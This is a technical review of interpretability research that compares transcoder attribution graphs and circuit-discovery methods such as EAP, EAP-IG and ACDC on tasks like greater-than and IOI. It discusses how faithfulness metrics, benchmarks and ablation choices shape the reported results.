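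The exact match on the prompt doesn't show that the transcoders are accurate, because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders miss, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Even a transcoder that output nothing would match exactly, since each MLP's entire output would be counted as error. The replacement score is a better guide. It measures the share of the influence on the output that comes from input tokens rather than from errors. On one prompt from a patent text, Ameisen and colleagues got a score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer.

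The graph also leaves out inactive features. If a model answers a question because something suppressed its "can't answer" features, those features don't appear.

### Goodfire's replication

Goodfire trained its transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text. It has 49,152 features per layer, 589,824 in all, and about 79 are active on an average token. Goodfire reports a token accuracy of 59%, presumably how often the replacement model's top token matches GPT-2 small's. This accuracy is a weak guide to the quality of the graphs. In a joint report by several AI companies and research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The predictions did get closer, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

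Goodfire built its graph from the single prompt with 1711. For each of the ten highest logits, it took the 16 last-token features with the strongest attribution, for a total of 160 before removing duplicates. It then ran about 100 prompts, one for each start year, and calculated how much each feature raises or lowers the logit of each possible end year. This gives a heatmap for each feature, with a row for each start year and a column for each end year. A feature that did the whole comparison would show a diagonal boundary, because the valid end years change with the start year, while a feature that always favours late years would show vertical bands.

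Goodfire describes nine features in detail. The layers in the table, counted from 0, follow from the feature numbers:

| Feature | Layer | Start years on which it acts | End years it raises | End years it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | 8 | Nearly all | Above 12, especially above 60 | Below 12 |
| 407684 | 8 | Nearly all | Above about 15 | Below 15 |
| 451291 | 9 | Many, with gaps | Above 39, and around 4 and 12 | Around 72 and 80 |
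| 461858 | 9 | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 | Above about 30 |
| 349410 | 7 | 11 only | Around 11 | – |
| 402486 | 8 | Below 27 | Low years | Higher years |
| 399423 | 8 | Odd years | Even years | Odd years |
| 456115 | 9 | Not stated | Ending in 0 or 5 | Ending in 1, 4, 6 or 9 |
| 475549 | 9 | Mostly some ending in 1 | Ending in 2 | – |

Some of this agrees well with the reference. The graph runs from the "11" in 1711 to the last token, and most of its activity is in late layers. Eight of the nine features are in layers 8 and 9, the first two of the reference's four MLP layers. The graph has no features in the other two, layers 10 and 11, but this doesn't contradict the reference, because a cross-layer feature in layer 8 can also supply part of the output of layers 9 to 11. The first two features in the table raise later years, as the reference's late MLP layers do. Goodfire also sees a broad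 similarity between the vertical bands in its heatmaps and those in the heatmaps of the neurons that Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied.

But the same two features hardly respond to the start year. Feature 425104 raises 62 even when the war began in 1790. Such a feature can still improve the score on this task without comparing years, because a late ending is valid for most start years. A model that always answered 99 would be right except when the war began in 1799. Unlike these features, the neurons in the reference do respond to the start year.

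Other features have the opposite problem and work only for a narrow range of start years. Feature 349410 affects the output only when the start year is 11, which looks more like a lookup table than a comparison. Such narrow features may appear partly because the features were chosen on one prompt. Suppose a transcoder has 10 features that respond to every start year and, for each of the 100 start years, 10 more that respond to that year alone. If all are equally strong when active, any single prompt activates 20 features, half of them narrow. In an average over all 100 prompts, each narrow feature scores a hundredth as much as a broad one, so the top ten are all broad. Hanna, Liu and Variengien chose their neurons by aggregating over many prompts. Goodfire suggests that doing the same might isolate a cleaner circuit, but averaging could also hide a mechanism that consists of narrow parts.

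Feature 402486 ranks 14th of 137 in influence, yet it favours low years over high ones, which seems to be the reverse of the task. Goodfire calls it seemingly incorrect, but it makes some sense because the model has to predict a plausible year, not just a valid one. A war that began in 1711 is more likely to have ended in 1720 than in 1790. If other features suppress the years up to 11, this one could help put the peak in the model's predictions just after them.

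The parity feature, 399423, is harder to reconcile with the reference. It ranks sixth of 146 for the logit of "20", and in ordinary text it responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". A later year doesn't have to be even. An easy test that doesn't need a transcoder is to check whether GPT-2 small favours even endings more after odd start years than after even ones. It should if the feature reflects something the model does and nothing else cancels it.

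We can't calculate a rate from these matches and mismatches. Goodfire picked the nine features by hand because they were particularly clear or interesting, so we don't know what the others do. Selection by hand is common in this kind of work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph.

Goodfire also notes that its two ways of interpreting a feature, text examples and heatmaps, often disagree. In ordinary text, feature 425104 responds to the largest year in a sequence, which suggests a comparison, but its heatmap barely depends on the start year. For feature 349410, the heatmap depends on the input but the text examples do not. One possible reason is that each heatmap covers a single feature in isolation and leaves out how later layers respond to it. Goodfire adds that the heatmap calculation was designed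 for ordinary model components, so it may not work for features that write to several layers. Goodfire reports no ablation or steering of any feature, so the graph is still a hypothesis about GPT-2 small.

### The same task with per-layer transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already analysed greater-than in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), using a separate transcoder for each MLP layer. On one prompt, the strongest paths led to features in layer 10, which got their input through attention head 1 in layer 9. This agrees with the earlier analysis, in which the MLP in layer 10 was also important.

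They then ran all 100 start years and ranked the layer-10 features by how much their activation varied. The top three look much more like a comparison than Goodfire's top features do. Each responds to a range of start years, raises the years after that range and lowers the years before it. But ranking by variance makes this result more likely. A feature that is equally active for every start year has zero variance and ranks last, however much it affects the output, whereas Goodfire's ranking doesn't penalise constant activation.

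The two analyses are closer than they seem. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that the layer approximates the comparison with a small set of features, each covering some start years and raising the years that follow. Goodfire's feature 461858, which acts on start years from 6 to 14 and raises 10 to 30, would fit into such a set, even though it seems not to match the neurons.

But both transcoders might share a bias. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness in Goodfire's graph likely comes from training transcoders to keep few features active. They also report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show features for particular combinations of numbers instead. The start years in GPT-2 small form an arc, and a transcoder could be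 cutting that arc into ranges in the same way.

One piece of evidence from Dunefsky and colleagues depends less on the choice of prompts. They used only the weights to identify the first-layer features most strongly connected, through head 1 in layer 9, to the important features in layer 10. The tokens that best activate those first-layer features include two-digit numbers, which make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

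Dunefsky and colleagues also ran an ablation in which they kept the highest-variance features or neurons in layer 10 and set the rest to zero. They scored the model by the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons, but adding the 24th feature sharply lowered the score. They suggest this may be because the feature raises all years about equally. That can't be the whole reason, because adding the same amount to every year's logit leaves the years' relative probabilities unchanged and, if anything, raises the score. The drop more likely comes from small differences between years or from the feature's effect on the last layer.

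They also plot the results without the 24th feature. That curve slightly overstates performance, because they identified this feature as the problem using the same prompts. Even replacing the MLP layer with the whole transcoder doesn't recover the model's full performance.

More recent work has strengthened the case for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these neuron features account for more than half of all feature activations. They are also more selective than the neurons they copy. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, which may be partly why transcoder features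 seem narrower than neurons on greater-than.

The remaining features match the MLP layer's response to small changes in its input much less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski also claim that only neuron features recur when they train a transcoder again from a different random start, but their own counts are less clear-cut. In their smallest transcoder, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features were neuron features, while in their largest it was only 10,500 of 22,000. Still, recurrence is a useful test for a surprising feature. If Goodfire trained a second transcoder and the parity feature didn't return, it would be hard to maintain that the feature belongs to GPT-2 small. (GPT-2's MLP layers have a different design from the ones in this study, so the proportions may not carry over.)

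### Perturbing the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which can give the same output as the original on a prompt and still respond differently when an experimenter alters a feature. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, explains that the graph has to be tested in the original model, because an experiment in the replacement model would agree with it by definition.

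Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by changing a feature's activation and calculating how this changes the transcoder's contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of layers. They then hold the original model's MLP outputs in those layers at the altered values and let the later layers compute as usual. They keep the attention patterns frozen, so the test can't detect effects that depend on changes in attention.

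Part of the result is nearly guaranteed. Suppose the graph contains a chain in which feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of "18". Suppressing A will almost certainly lower B, because the change in A reaches B through the same fixed weights that define the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this first effect comes "for free". The informative part is whether C and the logit also fall.

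In the case studies by Ameisen and colleagues, interventions usually had the predicted effects. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add 36 and 59, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the ones column. But suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 we would expect by the same reasoning. The tests are also coarse. The researchers typically altered whole groups of features at once, often had to push them to negative values to get a clear effect, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

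The broader tests leave less room for such choices. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the effect of ablating it on the output better than its direct edge to the logits, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation alone. The causal-thread check lacked this comparison with activation as a baseline. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between the graph's influence and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings. This correlation is strong, but the pairs presumably include direct neighbours, for which some agreement is guaranteed. It also ignores signs, so a graph could score well even if it confused promotion with suppression.

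Predictions get worse as effects pass through more layers. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The discrepancies grew with each further layer, more in the size of the changes than in their direction. They suspect the frozen normalisation is one cause of the errors in size. Goodfire's main features are in layers 8 and 9 of a 12-layer model, so their effects pass through few later layers, and the graph should be more reliable there than for a long chain. However, these figures come from the 18-layer model and may not hold for Goodfire's transcoder.

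### Later tests on open models

Several groups have since built attribution graphs for small open models. Lindsey and colleagues describe one for Gemma-2-2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". It has a path from Dallas through Texas features to features that promote "Austin", as well as direct paths from Dallas to Austin. In Llama-3.2-1B, Hanna and Mueller found features that mark where a clause ends, and intervening on them changed how the model continued an ambiguous sentence. Lindsey and colleagues judge the replicated graphs generally sensible, with some uninterpretable parts, but in many cases error nodes prevent them from tracing the important circuit.

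In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Their graphs contained features for "accountant" that fed into features for choosing "a" or "an".

Hanna and Ameisen set the accountant-type features to zero on prompts the model got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it got wrong. The first change made "an" less likely and the second made it much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen active features didn't improve performance, though ablating random ones occasionally harmed it. On prompts that needed "a", the more common article, neither change to the accountant-type features had much effect.

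They then repeated the experiment with all other features frozen, so the accountant-type features could only affect the output directly. Ablating these features now did less harm, and multiplying them made the answer worse as often as better. Most of the original effect must have passed through other features, which matches the prediction from the graph.

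## Measuring faithfulness directly

Altering a few features at a time, as Hanna and Ameisen did, tests individual links in a graph. To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model behaves the same way. A method that passes a recovery check can still fail this test, because overlap with a reference circuit counts all edges equally even though some matter far more than others.

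Suppose a reference circuit has ten edges: one from the input to a node M, three from M to attention heads in successive layers, three from those heads to the logits, and three from earlier heads to later ones. A candidate with every edge except the one from the input to M has a precision of 1 and a recall and IoU of 0.9. But when we corrupt everything outside the candidate, M receives only corrupted values, and so does everything after M. The output is the same as in the corrupted run, so the candidate doesn't reproduce the behaviour.

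Suppose the same model has three more heads that do the same job as the first three. Another candidate keeps the edge from the input to M but continues through these other heads, using nine edges that the reference lacks. It shares only one edge with the reference, so its IoU is 1/19, or about 0.05, but it can still preserve the behaviour as well as the reference does.

### The normalised score

Performance measures differ between tasks, so Hanna and colleagues put them on a common scale:

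$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here m is the circuit's performance on clean inputs when every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted activations. The full model's performance is b on clean inputs and b′ on corrupted ones. Suppose performance is measured by logit difference, with b = 3.5, b′ = −0.5 and m = 3.1. The score is (3.1 + 0.5)/(3.5 + 0.5) = 3.6/4 = 0.90, so the circuit preserves 90% of the difference between the full model's clean and corrupted performance.

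An empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1, but scores can fall outside this range. A circuit can score above 1 if it omits components that suppress the behaviour, and below 0 if it does worse than the corrupted run.

Wang and colleagues got their 87% for the IOI circuit by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, without subtracting a baseline. The two formulas nearly agree on IOI because the corrupted baseline there is close to zero. On other tasks it is far below zero, which changes the meaning of the 0.85 that Hanna and colleagues aim for. The last two columns of this table follow from the baselines they report for GPT-2 small:

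| Task | Full model | Corrupted | Performance at a score of 0.85 | Share of full model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (logit difference) | 3.80 | 0.03 | 3.23 | 85% |
| Gender bias (logit difference) | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.27 | 30% |
| Greater-than (probability difference) | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0.62 | 76% |
| Capital–country (logit difference) | 6.12 | −6.72 | 4.19 | 69% |
| Subject–verb agreement (probability difference) | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.11 | 70% |
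| Hypernymy (probability difference) | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.17 | 80% |

(Hypernymy is the task of naming a category, as in "diamonds, and other".)

The gender-bias task uses sentences such as "The nurse said that" and measures the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". The corrupted input replaces "nurse" with "man", which pushes the model strongly towards "he". Most of the range between the two baselines is therefore below zero, and a circuit with no preference between the pronouns would score 0.79. A circuit that scored 0.85 would show less than a third of the model's bias. The score measures how much of the change in output between the two inputs the circuit reproduces, so 0.85 alone doesn't show how little of the original preference is left.

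### Gradient methods against exact patching

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on these six tasks. For each method, they built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful. They grew each circuit backwards from the logits, at each step adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. This produced more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges overall, which can leave dead ends.

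No method was best on every task. On IOI, circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8 faithfulness, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when the measure was the logit difference. Exact patching was also slightly ahead on gender bias, but only up to 500 edges. EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 on greater-than for small circuits, and by at least 0.2 on capital–country at every size.

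The gap was wider on the last two tasks. EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges. On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while EAP got about halfway. Exact patching did not reach full faithfulness there either, which seems odd at first because EAP-IG is supposed to approximate it. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit omits heads that work against the right answer, which would raise its score but make the circuit less complete.

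Exact scores also needn't give the best circuit for a more general reason. Exact patching measures the effect of corrupting one edge while the rest of the model stays clean, whereas the faithfulness test corrupts nearly all the edges together. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about gradient methods, which score edges along a path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Patching the excluded edges takes the model off that path. In that paper's experiments, a newer method called CEAP gave more consistent circuits than EAP-IG, but not reliably more faithful ones.

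EAP-IG's advantage over EAP does not come from estimating the true effects more accurately overall. Hanna and colleagues found that the errors of both methods were far larger than the difference between them. Over the full list of edges, EAP's ranking agreed better with that of exact patching. EAP-IG's ranking agreed better only among the top 50 or so edges, which seem to matter most for faithfulness.

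A variant that takes less compute supports this reading. It averages two gradients, one on the clean input and one on the corrupted input, and did as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. In the earlier example of saturation, where the true effect was −1, this variant would give −3 × 0.5 = −1.5. That estimate is poor but large enough to keep the activation in the circuit, whereas EAP's score of 0 would drop it.

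In two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better wherever the methods differed. EAP's total failure on subject–verb agreement did not recur, though Hanna and colleagues didn't test very small circuits there.

### High overlap with low faithfulness

A case much like the missing bottleneck in the ten-edge example occurs in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits of about 250 edges for subject–verb agreement. EAP's circuit overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, in both nodes and edges, but it was much less faithful. This is probably because EAP left out a single edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, that the other methods ranked highly.

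The same problem appeared with circuits that researchers had found by hand. The smallest EAP circuit to include at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. For greater-than, the figure was 51%. Both circuits would have looked successful in a recovery check scored by node recall.

Part of this failure comes from counting nodes, since a circuit can include the right heads but connect them wrongly. The IOI reference also leaves out MLP layers, so 90% recall doesn't show whether the circuit includes the first MLP layer. These limits are specific to this reference and this way of counting, but most recovery checks have similar ones.

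Overlap does carry some information about faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues ran the circuit for each of nine tasks (the six above and three variants) on every other task, and compared the resulting faithfulness with the overlap between the two circuits. The correlation was 0.86 for node overlap and 0.83 for edge overlap. A straight-line fit on node overlap explained 74% of the variation in faithfulness, and adding edge overlap didn't improve the fit.

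Much of that fit comes from the easy cases, however. Circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks, and circuits that are nearly identical usually do. Between these extremes, overlap predicts little. For example, the hypernymy circuit scores 0.61 on capital–country, but the capital–country circuit scores only 0.2 on hypernymy. Their node IoU of 0.58 is the same in both directions, so it can't account for the difference. The circuits for two variants of greater-than have a similar node IoU, 0.64, and each works well on the other's task.

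The hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, which probably helps it on other tasks. Hanna and colleagues therefore also tried recall, which takes size into account. Recall captured the hypernymy circuit's wide coverage but wrongly predicted that other pairs of circuits, such as those for greater-than and hypernymy, would work on each other's tasks.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

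A method that leads at 200 edges may trail at 1,000, so a comparison at one size can mislead. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They join the results into a curve f(k), where k is the proportion of edges in the circuit, and compute two areas:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

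CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they outperform the full model. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, measures how far a circuit departs from the full model in either direction, so 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.4 raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.4 in CMD. CMD is therefore the relevant metric for faithfulness in the usual sense.

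The benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in GPT-2 small and three larger models (the largest is Llama-3.1 8B). It also includes an InterpBench-style model with a built-in IOI circuit. The true edges of that circuit are known, so the score there is an AUC for recovering them. These are some of the results:

| Method | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Recovery AUC, built-in circuit |
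|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs does best on average. Whole-node methods do badly because each node brings all its outgoing edges into the circuit. Exact edge patching does very well on GPT-2 small but badly on Qwen. Its results may have suffered because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, and because it scores each edge separately.

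The methods rank differently in the recovery column than in the CMD columns. EAP with mean ablation does poorly on GPT-2 small but has the second-best AUC in the table. The different models may explain some of this. The CMD tests also replace activations with those from a paired prompt, which favours methods that use the same replacement to find the circuit. A good recovery score on one model doesn't guarantee faithful circuits on another.

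CMD also gives little weight to small circuits. Because k runs from 0 to 1 on a linear scale, circuits with up to 2% of the edges account for only about 2% of the area, while half of the area lies between the circuit with 50% of the edges and the full model. A method whose circuits scored 0 at every size up to half the model would have a CMD of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, the same as random scores get on GPT-2 small.

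Suppose a method fails completely at every size up to 2% and is perfect from 5% onwards. Its error is 1 from 0.1% to 2%, which contributes 0.019, and then falls linearly to 0 at 5%, which contributes 0.015. The CMD is about 0.03, the same as for EAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. In the earlier IOI comparison, exact patching led the gradient methods by about 0.2 up to 1,000 edges, or 3% of the model. A lead of that size changes CMD by at most 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006. Differences of 0.01 in CMD are therefore nearly useless for choosing between methods if the aim is a circuit small enough to study, and we need to compare the curves at small sizes instead.

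### Newer results on the benchmark

Later in 2025, a competition based on the benchmark evaluated teams' circuits on a hidden test set. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams. One team noticed that an edge can have a positive score on some prompts and a negative one on others, so it resampled the training prompts many times and dropped the edges whose sign kept changing. This gave a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, however, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

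Mondorf and colleagues (2025) averaged three EAP variants with a version of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG scores. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, they claim the lowest CMD and the highest CPR for this combination. The published table supports the CPR claim, but it supports the CMD claim for only one of the three task-model pairs they tested. They didn't test the method on the two larger models.

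A third method scores whole paths from input to output. Its CMD was 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, the same pattern as for exact patching. A method developed only on GPT-2 small may therefore not work as well on other models.

Arad and colleagues list a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 for EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small. One set of circuits can't produce both figures, because an average faithfulness of 1.85 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 0.85. Presumably the CPR circuits include only edges with positive scores, while the CMD circuits include edges of either sign. In that case, a high CPR shows that a method can find components that help with the task, but it is weak evidence of how closely any one circuit matches the model.

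*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) presents a method that does about as well as EAP and EAP-IG on both measures. Most of the CPRs the paper gives for EAP-IG are close to 1, as we'd expect if the same circuits produced both scores, so they aren't comparable with the 1.85.

### Six choices in an ablation experiment

So far, the score has depended on the circuit, the size and the task. It also depends on how the experimenter performs the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list six choices:

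1. the units of the graph, such as layers, heads, neurons or features
2. whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
3. the replacement value
4. whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
5. whether to start from a clean run and corrupt it, or start from a corrupted run and restore parts of it
6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

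The last two choices determine what the experiment tests. Corrupting everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and corrupting the circuit itself tests whether it is necessary. One can also start from a corrupted run and restore the circuit's clean activations. This differs from the first test because the restored activations can influence later components through edges that aren't in the circuit, so computation outside the circuit may be attributed to it.

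The published IOI circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on the other choices. Its 87% score comes from ablating nodes, although Wang and colleagues specified the circuit by edges at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%. A score that high is troubling because the circuit probably omits something that normally restrains the model's answer.

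For the same circuit, resampling gave lower faithfulness scores than mean ablation, and ignoring token positions also lowered the score. Computing the mean over more prompts raised it, and it was higher for prompts in which the repeated name comes first.

The score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. If we average first, the circuit recovers (3 + 1)/(4 + 0.1) = 98%. If we divide first, it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 1,000% on the second, an average of 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got much higher figures by dividing first, including tens of thousands of percent on some single prompts.

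Averaging first avoids these extremes but hides how much faithfulness varies between prompts. In tests of the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can match the model on average because it overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others.

Other circuits' faithfulness scores also vary with the test. The Docstring circuit scores much higher under mean ablation of edges than under resampling, and its score drops if the test keeps components only at the specified token positions. A circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which sport an athlete plays never gives the right answer under resampling, because the replacement activations come from an athlete in a different sport and push the model towards that sport. This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed only to locate where the model recalls the fact. But calling the circuit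 sufficient for the task without naming the ablation would be a mistake.

The choice of ablation can also change the ranking of discovery methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran EAP, EAP-IG and a related method called EAP-GP on IOI in GPT-2 small and tested the circuits in two ways:

| Method | Patching test | Zero ablation | IoU with published heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
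| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The methods are equally good when judged by patching alone, but the circuit with the highest overlap does by far the worst under zero ablation. The results don't prove that EAP is the best of the three, because they come from one random seed and zero ablation can break a model for reasons unrelated to the task. They still support the paper's recommendation to report several scores side by side.

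Miller and colleagues argue that we can't define the correct circuit without specifying the ablation, even in a compiled model. In the Tracr program that computes the proportion of "x" tokens, the edge that carries token positions is essential under zero ablation but unnecessary under resampling, because resampling leaves positions unchanged.

Conmy and colleagues had used zero ablation to define the true circuits of their two Tracr programs, which explains ACDC's low AUCs with corrupted activations. When Miller and colleagues redefined the circuits by resampling and scored edges throughout, ACDC and both rival methods recovered them perfectly. The IOI circuit also depends on the type of ablation. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing activations with their mean over similar sentences leaves that behavior intact, so it tests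 only how the model chooses between names.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

The exact values of these scores would matter less if they all ranked circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested whether they do, using pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, using KL divergence to compare its predictions with the model's. They measured its behaviour on 100 other prompts, as the share on which it gives the same answer as the model or, for greater-than, a valid year. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit that behaves better has the lower faithfulness.

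Some of the circuits were edited versions of the reference circuits, in which Geng and colleagues swapped anywhere from one component to 75% of the components for others from outside the circuit. The rest came from running four discovery methods 30 times per task, each time on different prompts. One of the four, Edge-SP, learns a mask over the edges. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs for each ablation used to measure faithfulness:

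| Source of the circuits | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited IOI circuit | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Edited greater-than circuit | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Edited Docstring circuit | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Edited Acronym circuit | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| EAP, all four tasks | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG, all four tasks | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC, all four tasks | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
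| Edge-SP, all four tasks | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Under resampling, faithfulness misranks 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs from the discovery methods. This is much better than tossing a coin, which would misrank at most half, but far from reliable. Under zero ablation, faithfulness is no better than a coin on greater-than. Changing the metric doesn't help much. On the discovery methods' circuits under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, the probability difference 17.6%, and the logit difference 16.4%.

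The performance gap between misranked circuits varies widely. Among misranked greater-than pairs under zero ablation, the better-scoring circuit gave a valid year about 26 percentage points less often than the other. Among misranked pairs of the discovery methods' circuits under resampling, the average gap was only 0.9 to 2.0 points. On IOI, each circuit gives 300 answers (100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations), so one point is three answers, and some of these reversals may be noise. Repeated runs of one method also tend to produce circuits of similar quality, which are harder to rank than a reference circuit and a heavily damaged copy of it.

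KL divergence and agreement can also rank two circuits in opposite orders without either measure being wrong. KL divergence depends on the whole distribution of predictions, while agreement depends only on the top answer. A small shift in probability can change the top answer when two answers are nearly tied, and a much larger shift elsewhere can leave it unchanged.

A deeper limitation is that the behavioural measure itself uses resampling. To get a circuit's answers, Geng and colleagues have to ablate everything outside it, and they always do so with activations from other prompts, so it is unsurprising that faithfulness agrees with this measure better under resampling than under zero ablation. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on greater-than shows that the two ablations rank the same circuits very differently, but it doesn't by itself show that the resampling order is correct. Geng and colleagues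 also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism.

They attribute the misrankings to the way ablation changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. Suppose a component inside the circuit outputs max(0, s + c − 1), where s is a signal from inside the circuit and c is a constant 1 from a component outside it. With s = 1, the output is 1. Resampling leaves c at 1, so the circuit still works. Zero ablation sets c to 0, so the output drops to 0 and the circuit appears to fail, even though s still reaches the component unchanged. A circuit that carries less of the signal but doesn't need c could then score higher.

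To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues picked 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They restored the original activations on some edges outside the circuits and checked whether the better-behaved circuit now ranked higher on faithfulness. It did in 96 of the 100 cases, on prompts they hadn't used to choose the edges. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the possible groups of edges, typically the excluded inputs to a single node, was enough.

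This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the wrong order, though the search was generous. It allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and its highest setting restored 80% of the groups, so much of the original model was running again. Applying the same search to correctly ranked pairs would help to interpret the 96. If those pairs flipped just as easily, the reversals would be better evidence that the rankings are fragile than of what caused the errors. Restoration isn't a better score in its own right either, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit should have computed itself.

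### What to report

A report of a faithfulness score needs to include enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and see how other choices might have changed the result. For the ablation, these details are the replacement value, the prompts it came from, whether it was applied to nodes or edges, and at which token positions. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form its discoverers gave it, so a circuit given as a list of edges at particular positions should be tested by ablating edges at those positions. Where there is no obvious choice, as between mean ablation and resampling, it's worth reporting both results.

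Researchers should report the metric's raw values as well as the normalised score, because a score of 0.85 can mean most of the model's preference or less than a third of it, as the gender-bias task shows. They should state whether they averaged before or after dividing, and give the spread across prompts. They should also give scores at several circuit sizes within the range that someone would study, leaving dead ends out of the size count.

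For the worked example at the start, a full report might give logit differences of 3.1 for the circuit, 3.5 for the full model and −0.5 on corrupted inputs, and explain that these were averaged over 1,000 prompts before dividing. It would also state that all edges outside the circuit carried paired corrupted activations at every token position, and that the circuit had 320 edges after pruning, or 1.0% of the model's edges.

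A recovery check should test the reference circuit in the same way as the candidate. When Geng and colleagues did this, the Docstring circuit matched the model's answer only 34% of the time, far less often than the published IOI circuit did on its own task. ACDC's circuits for Docstring averaged 36%, and Edge-SP's averaged 37%. Low overlap with a reference like that may not be a fault in the method.

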